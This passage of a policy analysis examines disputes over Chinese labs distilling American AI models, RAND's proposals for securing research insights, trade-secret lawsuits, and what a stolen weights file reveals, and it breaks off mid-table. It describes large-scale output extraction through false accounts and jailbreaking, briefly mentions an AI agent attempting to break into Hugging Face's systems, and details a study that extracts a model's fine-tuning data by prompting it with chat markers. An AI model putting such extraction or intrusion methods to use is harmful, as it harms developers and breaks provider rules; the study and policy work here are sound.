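After American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 27 July that the charge lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It repeated both points after the joint advisory, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It also called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly. The Associated Press (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who credited China's AI development to "high-level technological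 self-reliance".

The commerce ministry does not address the false accounts in either of its statements. It comes closest when it calls the American companies' broad geographic restrictions unfair terms, but that is a complaint about the rule and leaves open whether anyone broke it. The ministry also offers no evidence about how the Chinese models were trained.

The ministry's argument about timing is better. In July it pointed out that Chinese models were appearing very soon after the American ones they had supposedly copied. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Freifeld reported that Anthropic disabled access to Fable worldwide for part of those five weeks, after the US Commerce Department imposed restrictions on 12 June. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thought it almost impossible to train a model as strong as K3 on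 Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The joint advisory nevertheless says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report, also from September, does not support this. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out. Moonshot could also have added some Fable answers in the last weeks of post-training, and MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests that a lab can redirect its collection quickly. Even so, Fable could hardly account for most of K3's abilities. Months of answers from Opus are a more plausible source of help.

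### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters published evidence that does not depend on the American labs' records. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies were writing software to automate distillation and hiring specialists to prepare the training material.

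Published papers openly describe using OpenAI's models to help train other models. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to produce plans for teams of cooperating AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work.

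These projects are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, and the people behind them published their methods. They confirm that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, train on the outputs of American models, but not that anyone used false accounts or made the hundred million exchanges. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly in training.

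Researchers have also looked for traces of distillation in the models themselves. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who got past several Chinese models' scripted answers about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests distillation, but the web is full of chatbot transcripts, and a model can pick up such claims from ordinary pretraining text. Cheung considers distillation a serious problem but judges its role in China's AI industry to be "not decisive".

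Chinese government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make models cheap enough for factories. This makes the charge that officials knew about the campaigns easy to believe, but it is far from evidence that the government ordered any of them.

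The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how much distillation matters. An American official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Another source said Chinese developers have in recent months asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

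## The view that research ideas matter more than weights or outputs

Some people think labs should worry most about losing know-how, because a better training method improves every later model, while stolen weights or outputs give a rival one model at most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American labs to work out the main ideas behind human-level AI within a year or two, well before there were any weights of such a system to steal. He argued that a country that obtained those ideas would gain as much as it would from a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He thought the ideas would be easy to steal, because labs hardly vetted the people who knew them and some of those people discussed them at parties.

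RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is the fullest treatment of the subject. It starts from the pace of improvement. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold saving each year. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power could make up the difference with methods about 27 months more advanced, since a tenfold saving takes 3.3 halvings. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the 2024 study behind the figure, put the halving time anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold gap could equal anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years of progress.

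However, labs published many of their methods during that period, so rivals could get much of the saving by reading them. The trend therefore indicates what better methods are worth in general, but it does not isolate the value of the methods a lab keeps secret, and RAND does not try to estimate that value.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main argument is about what a thief could do with a stolen idea. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which people pick the better of two answers. A spy who had stolen the technique before OpenAI and DeepMind researchers described it in 2017 would have had no model to run, but the spy's employer could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that certain insights are "in some respects" more valuable than any single model, and they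 take no position on which ones a lab should keep secret.

People who hold this view also point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after using, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. DeepSeek also developed several of the methods itself, so its success is weak evidence about theft, though it is good evidence that ideas can partly replace chips.

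### How ideas get out

RAND's team lists 44 ways of stealing insights, in the same nine categories that the 2024 report used for weights. Most come from that report, but six are new. Five of the new ones exist because people can pass on an idea by talking about it or showing it. A thief can coax an employee into letting something slip, learn from a former employee, read a screen over someone's shoulder, or watch and listen from outside or inside the building. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later reveals insights.

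Some older spying methods matter more for stealing ideas than for stealing weights. A hidden microphone may be all someone needs to learn a training trick, but it is only an early step in a long operation to steal weights.

Twenty experts in AI and security took part in the study, which draws mostly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated the human routes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including a single person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. Several other routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, were also open to everyone because they depend on the lab's mistakes and require little skill. The participants worried most about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people. Staff can accidentally reveal secrets in a conference talk or a casual conversation, and software can't prevent this.

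RAND built these ratings from each expert's yes-or-no judgements, so a high rating means only that most experts thought a route was feasible.

AI tools inside the lab are a newer worry, because a coding assistant that can search the entire codebase may show employees research they have no permission to see.

### Dividing up what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels to defend against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the ones below it and assumes that the lab already has the matching protections for weights.

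| Level | Some of the measures it adds for ideas | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models | Minimal |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable storage for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encrypted barriers between compartments, isolated networks, rules on foreign travel and social media | Likely to change how the organisation works |
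| 5 | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing research so that no single person or computer holds all of it. At level two, staff informally tell only the people who need to know. At level three, the lab defines the compartments in writing, gives them codewords, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At level four, the operating system and encryption enforce the boundaries, so that even an administrator in one compartment cannot open another's files. If a foreign intelligence service got an agent hired, the agent would learn about only one line of research. At level five, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers.

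OpenAI's single code repository would sit badly even with level two, if the account that people familiar with it gave Reuters is right.

Researchers have good reasons to dislike compartments. Improving a model often means combining work on its architecture, data and post-training, and a person confined to one of these may not notice that a change in another would help. RAND's report acknowledges that the rule against belonging to two compartments is especially difficult for AI research. The experts consulted for it mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden in a particular company. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray signals, but most of those with an intelligence background considered both essential against states.

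RAND's comparison with weights explains why ideas are more burdensome to protect. Its 2024 report calls for labs to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and that one rule eliminates many kinds of attack. Labs can't apply such a rule to ideas, because researchers work with them on laptops, in messages and in conversation. Protecting ideas therefore restricts nearly everyone's daily work, not just that of the few people who handle the weights.

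According to RAND, a lab might reasonably choose level four for its weights and level two for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Even a lab that considers its ideas more valuable may get more protection for its money by guarding the weights, since it knows where they are. It would have to secure them anyway, because a thief can learn some of its techniques from the weights file.

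### From open papers to selective silence

Labs used to publish more of their methods. Google published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mix of text it was trained on. In 2022 DeepMind explained how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text, and OpenAI described the human-feedback training that it soon used for ChatGPT. Researchers wanted credit for their work, and publishing made it easier for companies to hire them.

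OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, broke with this practice. It included test results and a long discussion of safety, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

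Chinese labs have been more open. DeepSeek published a series of detailed papers in 2024 and 2025, including one on GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training rewards the ones that beat the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek's report on V3 covers the architecture, the training hardware and many engineering choices, and other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, have published comparably detailed descriptions. American developers have since used GRPO too. Because the leading labs are secretive, some of the most useful public know-how now comes from China.

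Readers of a research paper learn a method and, just as usefully, that it works. DeepSeek's R1 report of January 2025 showed that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could by itself lead a model to reason at length. Unusually, it also described two more complicated approaches that had failed. One rewarded each intermediate step, and the other searched through many partial solutions. Other teams can then skip these approaches, or at least try them last.

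Most papers leave such failures out, and DeepSeek's papers are incomplete in other ways. The company has not released R1's training data. A method also has many settings, such as how fast to adjust the weights and how to mix different kinds of task. The best values depend on the model and the data, so a rival has to find its own values by experiment or hire someone who has already done it.

### Staff moves and the courts

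Hiring is easy in California, where most of the American labs are based, because the state does not let employers stop people from leaving for a competitor. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) describes trade-secret law as one of the few tools a company has left. Staff have moved freely between AI companies for years. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, several of them to start their own companies. Two recent cases give an idea of what the law can do about the secrets departing staff may take with them.

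Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year, while a Chinese start-up was recruiting him as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. A company document he circulated, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

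According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This know-how about running a data centre is of limited use to anyone without a very large number of chips.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which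 he thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to take Google's property.

The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three related firms. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

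xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the kind of leak that worries Aschenbrenner and RAND. The company sued in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of poaching its engineers to get at secrets about its chatbot, Grok. The first version relied heavily on the fact that eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. By the end the case had shrunk to one event. xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had disclosed its reinforcement learning and post-training methods for Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI staff who were recruiting him.

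Lin dismissed the revised suit on 15 June and did not allow another attempt. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI asked for secrets or knew it was hearing any, and that merely receiving them is not enough. She considered it normal for employers to ask candidates about their past work. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

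xAI has taken the dispute to a federal appeals court, where it filed its opening brief in August. It argues that Lin's ruling sets "an impossibly high bar" and gives bad actors a way to avoid liability (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, but the court refused at the end of September, finding that xAI's failed claims were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, 2026).

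Even a plaintiff who got past this stage would have trouble proving that a competitor had used a stolen method. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. Ding's uploads left records on Google's network and in his cloud account. Apple sued OpenAI in July over secrets about its devices, alleging that a former engineer downloaded dozens of files and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring parts and prototypes. Those are only allegations, but a court can examine the downloads and objects involved. Someone who explains a training method from memory leaves much less evidence, so the law is weakest against the leaks that RAND's experts thought hardest to prevent.

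### How far copied ideas carry a follower

If labs differed mainly in their ideas, a lab that obtained its rivals' ideas should catch up quickly and cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could do so, and finds that copying can be quick.

The clearest example is AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind presented in late 2020. Outsiders knew its general design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. The team published in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind released its full method. RoseTTAFold also used roughly half as much computing, which may explain some of the gap, though Epoch AI suspects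 DeepMind's method was more efficient.

Reasoning models followed a similar course. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 along with its method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing that o1 did, but its figure for o1 is a rough guess. DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, since OpenAI had likely finished o1 some time before announcing it. In both cases the announcement itself helped the followers, because a lab that knows something is possible can put its best people on the problem with much less fear of wasting their time.

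Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing. A lab that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. Large labs also read small labs' papers and can afford to hire their researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so staff moves may not favor the labs that are behind.

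Spending on computing offers another test. A company that already knows what works should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs, which produce the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this share for OpenAI and two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their costs.

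| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

The last column covers experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers spend less on experiments, but Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would also drop to about 12 per cent without its video models. Epoch AI concludes that followers still need to run their own costly experiments despite copying ideas. Denain and Wu are more cautious and call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

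People who think ideas matter most can interpret the same table differently. MiniMax spent about a fortieth as much as OpenAI on everything apart from final runs, and Zhipu about a twenty-fourth. Their models were weaker, but not in proportion to the gap in spending. A follower that saves on some experiments may also spend the savings on other experiments, which would leave its percentages unchanged, so percentages alone cannot show how much the copying saved.

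The more serious problem for the view is that model outputs may help followers more than research ideas do. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows a tenfold computing gap severalfold, and finds this the most convincing of the explanations it considered for how smaller labs keep up. A supporter of the ideas view can reply that Epoch AI's examples involve rivals working from public hints. A thief with the full recipe, including the settings and failures, would have less left to discover, though nobody has measured how much that would save.

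Secrecy is also worth less when rivals can copy methods quickly. On RAND's trend, a lab that keeps a typical method to itself for seven months, the time it took to come close to AlphaFold 2, gains the equivalent of about 1.8 times more computing. Aschenbrenner feared that a thief would gain a tenfold advantage. For that, a leak would have to include many methods at once, or one exceptional method that rivals could not work out from the finished model.

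## The view that training on rivals' outputs is normal and the harm overstated

Some people accept much of what the American labs say happened but regard training on another company's outputs as ordinary work in AI development. They think any wrongdoing lies in how a company got the outputs, and they expect strict limits to hurt small developers more than Chinese labs. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo open models at the research institute Ai2, has argued this for months. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes a similar case to American policymakers. The Chinese government goes further and has never conceded that anyone used false accounts.

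### Everyday practice

The best-known evidence that the practice is normal is Elon Musk's testimony on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Asked if that was a yes, he said, "Partly." He later told the court that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate your AI", according to Reuters reporting in TechRound. Validating can mean no more than checking one model's answers with another, so his testimony leaves open how much training xAI did on OpenAI's outputs. He also had a reason to describe the practice as universal, since he had just admitted that his company did it. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes the practice as common but "less and less accepted".

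Developers' own descriptions of their models are better evidence. Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company pretrained it from scratch, then ran the first round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That round used a small fraction of the computing. Most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. The practice also predates the current dispute. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Stanford's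 Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, whose makers fine-tuned them on text from OpenAI's GPT models or from people's conversations with those models.

Not all of these examples help the accused labs. Moonshot gives Kimi K2.5 away, so Thinking Machines did not need a false account to use it. Its case supports only the claim that the technique is respectable, which Anthropic concedes. xAI and the part of Olmo's data that came from closed models are closer comparisons, because providers of closed models generally forbid customers to use their APIs to build competing language models.

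According to Interconnects, though, the providers hardly enforced that rule. American academics and open-model builders worried about losing access in 2022 and 2023 but mostly stopped in 2024. Lambert knows of one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, in which a provider restricted a company's accounts. A rule that is rarely enforced for years starts to look optional. The providers can answer that they tolerated small projects that posed no threat to them.

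The accused labs are also working at a larger scale. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, and in February Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. That size is within the range Interconnects estimated for the campaigns Anthropic had reported by then. If each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Interconnects guessed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's set. Even if much of that never became training data, "everyone does it" is a weaker defence now than it was in February.

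Lambert, like the former Alibaba engineer who spoke to Reuters, thinks API calls appeal to labs as a substitute for chips. The Olmo team also needed synthetic data, and got it using donated cloud credits and millions of hours of chip time on a supercomputer.

### The phrase "distillation attack"

Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it ties a core technique to the misconduct of a few companies. He compares it with the argument over the terms "open-source" and "open-weight", which ended with everyone saying "open models" and few people knowing the difference. Politicians who only hear distillation described as an attack may write rules against all of it. He would call what the accused labs did abuse or jailbreaking (getting a model to reveal what its developer meant to withhold).

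He also gives an example of how hard it would be to write a rule against distilled models. Suppose a developer uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of examples, then trains a small model on them to do one job, such as turning PDFs into clean text. The small model processes an enormous number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT. A regulator would have to decide how many steps back in a model's training history to look.

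The White House accepts part of this view. Its memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, concerns "adversarial" distillation, meaning industrial-scale campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology is unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). SCSP likewise distinguishes authorised from unauthorised access.

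There is also a case for keeping the word, because "abuse" would cover both a student in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller and a lab that collects a hundred million exchanges. Both get around the same restriction, but only the lab uses the answers to build a competitor to Claude.

Axios reads the administration as treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through false accounts, evasion or broken terms as theft. That leaves cases such as xAI's unclear. OpenAI's lawyer clearly did not think OpenAI had agreed to the distillation, but Musk gave no figure for its scale, and nobody has accused xAI of the kind of account fraud that Anthropic describes.

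Sokhansanj argues that the right policy depends on what it is meant to prevent. The government can help labs find fraudulent accounts and proxy networks if the aim is to stop foreign competitors from getting access they shouldn't have. But if the concern is the spread of dangerous capabilities, someone first has to find out whether distillation adds to those capabilities. He wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to study that question, along with whether a student model keeps its teacher's safeguards and whether existing open-weight models would help a rival just as much.

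One of his reasons for doubt now looks weaker. In July he pointed out that DeepSeek, among the strongest Chinese developers, accounted for very few of the exchanges Anthropic had reported, which suggested that its distillation was nothing special. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was about 80 times higher. That figure strengthens the case for his study, because it counts requests and doesn't measure how much DeepSeek benefited from them.

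### Who learned from whom

The labs that object to copying have also learned a great deal from others. Sokhansanj points out that they benefited from open-source software and published research, trained on "the commons of human knowledge", and use their customers' data to improve their models. American developers now draw on Chinese work too. Thinking Machines says that the arrangement of specialised sub-networks in Inkling largely follows DeepSeek-V3.

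In March the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, with a report on how it was trained. Developers then found a Kimi label in the software's responses, and a co-founder admitted that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5. According to Fudan University, an employee later said that about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

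China's commerce ministry bases its charge of a double standard on American companies' own reports about their models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It also argues that distillation helps developing countries close the gap. The ministry is right about the American reports, as Inkling and Nemotron show. But Moonshot published Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic does not even sell Claude in China. The ministry's case would be stronger if it compared the Chinese labs with xAI.

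The complaint is more uncomfortable for the labs when it comes from writers, who never offered their work. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to Anthropic's February accusation. Five months earlier, the company had settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Musk asked on X how the Chinese labs dared to "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

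Anthropic's conduct towards authors doesn't excuse anyone else's towards Anthropic, but the books case offers a useful parallel. In June 2025 the court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. Applied to model outputs, the same distinction would permit training on text that a company had obtained honestly and condemn obtaining it by fraud. That is close to Lambert's position, and it is awkward for both Anthropic and the Chinese labs.

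It would also let a customer pay under its own name and train a competitor on the answers, which the closed providers want to stop. The providers can point out that such a customer agreed to their terms before receiving any answers, whereas a lab that scrapes a public web page has usually not agreed to any terms. Their critics think this rule favours whoever is powerful enough to set terms. According to Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would make terms against distillation illegal.

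Lambert is sympathetic to that conclusion but rejects the reasoning behind it. Thompson thinks distillation is becoming more important as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that it is becoming less important, because outputs mostly help at the start of post-training, and that stage now accounts for a smaller share of a model's ability. One risk of Thompson's proposal is that a provider that could no longer forbid distillation might keep its best model for its own products, though Lambert doubts that any leading lab will give up its API soon.

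### What strict limits would cost

Lambert does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears that a House bill, the White House's measures and congressional scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models will together create so much legal uncertainty that universities and small firms stop using them. He estimates that a replacement would take at least six months to build and to win wide use, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off Chinese open models.

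Florian Brand, Lambert's podcast co-host, says that when an AI agent tried to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company's staff wanted to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM, a less capable Chinese model. Lambert concludes that a ban would leave American defenders with fewer tools than attackers elsewhere. This is a fair point, but American labs could also solve the problem by letting verified defenders past the safeguards.

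The measures under discussion in Washington were narrower than a ban. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the steps so far do not match the scale of the threat and that policy should also deal with the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

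But sanctions on a lab can affect people who only use its published models. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that distil covertly on an industrial scale. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organisations, and Axios reports that adding Chinese AI labs to it would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Punishing Moonshot for using false accounts could therefore take Kimi away from developers who never used a false account. Lambert's fear is well founded on this point, despite the administration's assurances about open models.

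Sokhansanj worries more about concentration. If labs gained broad rights over their outputs, the companies with the most computing power and user data could keep learning from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. Fudan University, though hostile to the American position, clearly explains the opposing argument about investment. Frontier models cost billions to train, and a competitor that gets similar abilities cheaply reduces the return on that money. If the return fell far enough, fewer companies would pay for the next model. Which danger is greater depends largely on how much ability a rival can get from outputs.

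Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital thinks that cutting off distillation would set some Chinese labs back only temporarily. He writes in his newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) that independent labs distil because they lack good data. China has had no real equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples, but he thinks such an industry would be easy to build once there is demand. He has also suggested that letting some distillation continue might keep a competitor behind, because a lab that relies on copying never learns how to lead.

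That suggestion makes sense only if distillation matters a lot to these labs, which Lambert doubts. Xu also expected labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, to need it much less because they have data from their own users. Anthropic has since accused both of distillation, and Alibaba's count is the highest of all. A temporary setback for its rivals could also help Anthropic a lot, because it expects AI to take over much research work soon.

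### Common ground

The Americans on the two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Lambert says that nobody should be able to extract from an API what its developer did not intend to reveal, and he called Anthropic's concern "very fair". Xu defends the company's right to refuse service, as a restaurant can. Sokhansanj supports prosecuting people who use false identities to get back in after a lab has cut them off. He would keep sanctions available too, though he doubts they would stop much distillation.

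Both sides also want the labs to share what they know about fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing so by April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University cites. Sokhansanj also proposes antitrust guidance so that competitors can cooperate without legal risk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought that coordination could help (Michigan Public, 2026).

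They still disagree about companies that buy answers openly and train on them, and about whether to punish a lab in ways that also restrict its published models. The Chinese government has not joined even the basic agreement about false accounts. In September it threatened countermeasures and offered talks on AI between the two governments.

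## What a rival can learn from a set of weights

The evidence so far suggests that a copy of a model's weights gives a rival everything the model can do, nearly all of its design and some of its post-training data, but little of the knowledge the lab would use to build its next model. Part of the disagreement over whether to guard weights or ideas first is about how much of the research the weights reveal. If they revealed all of it, a lab that lost its weights would lose its ideas too.

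### What the files show directly

A weights file is a list of named tables of numbers, and a rival can work out most of the model's structure from the tables' names and dimensions. Every layer has a similar set of tables, so counting the sets gives the number of layers. One table has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and the length of its rows shows how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. In DeepSeek-V3 that table has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers. In models built from specialised sub-networks, known as experts, each expert has its own tables, so a rival can count the experts too. The format of the numbers also shows how much precision the developer thought the model needed, as with Kimi K3's four-bit weights.

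A few settings do not appear in the tables, such as how many experts process each token. Developers usually list these in a short configuration file. Without it, a thief could try plausible values and keep the ones that make the model write sensible text. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is another small file that the lab's servers need to run the model, so a thief who reached the weights would probably find it nearby. An unfamiliar kind of layer would cause more trouble. The tables do not show how the model combines their numbers, so the thief would want the lab's code as well.

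### Traces of the training data

A model's weights are far too small to hold all its pretraining text. Ai2 publishes all the training data for its OLMo 2 models, including 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text. That is roughly 860 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter version, which takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning set has only 939,000 examples and about 1.3 billion tokens, or some 5 gigabytes. The model could in principle have memorised much of it, and fine-tuning data is the kind that labs try hardest to keep to themselves.

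Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested how much of that fine-tuning set OLMo 2 would repeat. In post-training data for chat models, special markers surround each request and answer. A model given only the opening marker tends to write a request and answer like those in its post-training data. The team generated a million such texts with the 13-billion-parameter model and looked for the nearest match to each in the fine-tuning set.

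The team first compared the texts letter by letter and found almost no matches. They then used an embedding model, which converts each text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By a conservative estimate, this found ten times as many matches. In one, OLMo 2 had reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with its working and answer, changing little except the wrong options.

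To test whether the extracted text was useful, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 once on the original set and once on about 930,000 extracted examples filtered with another model.

| Test | Score after original data | Score after extracted data |
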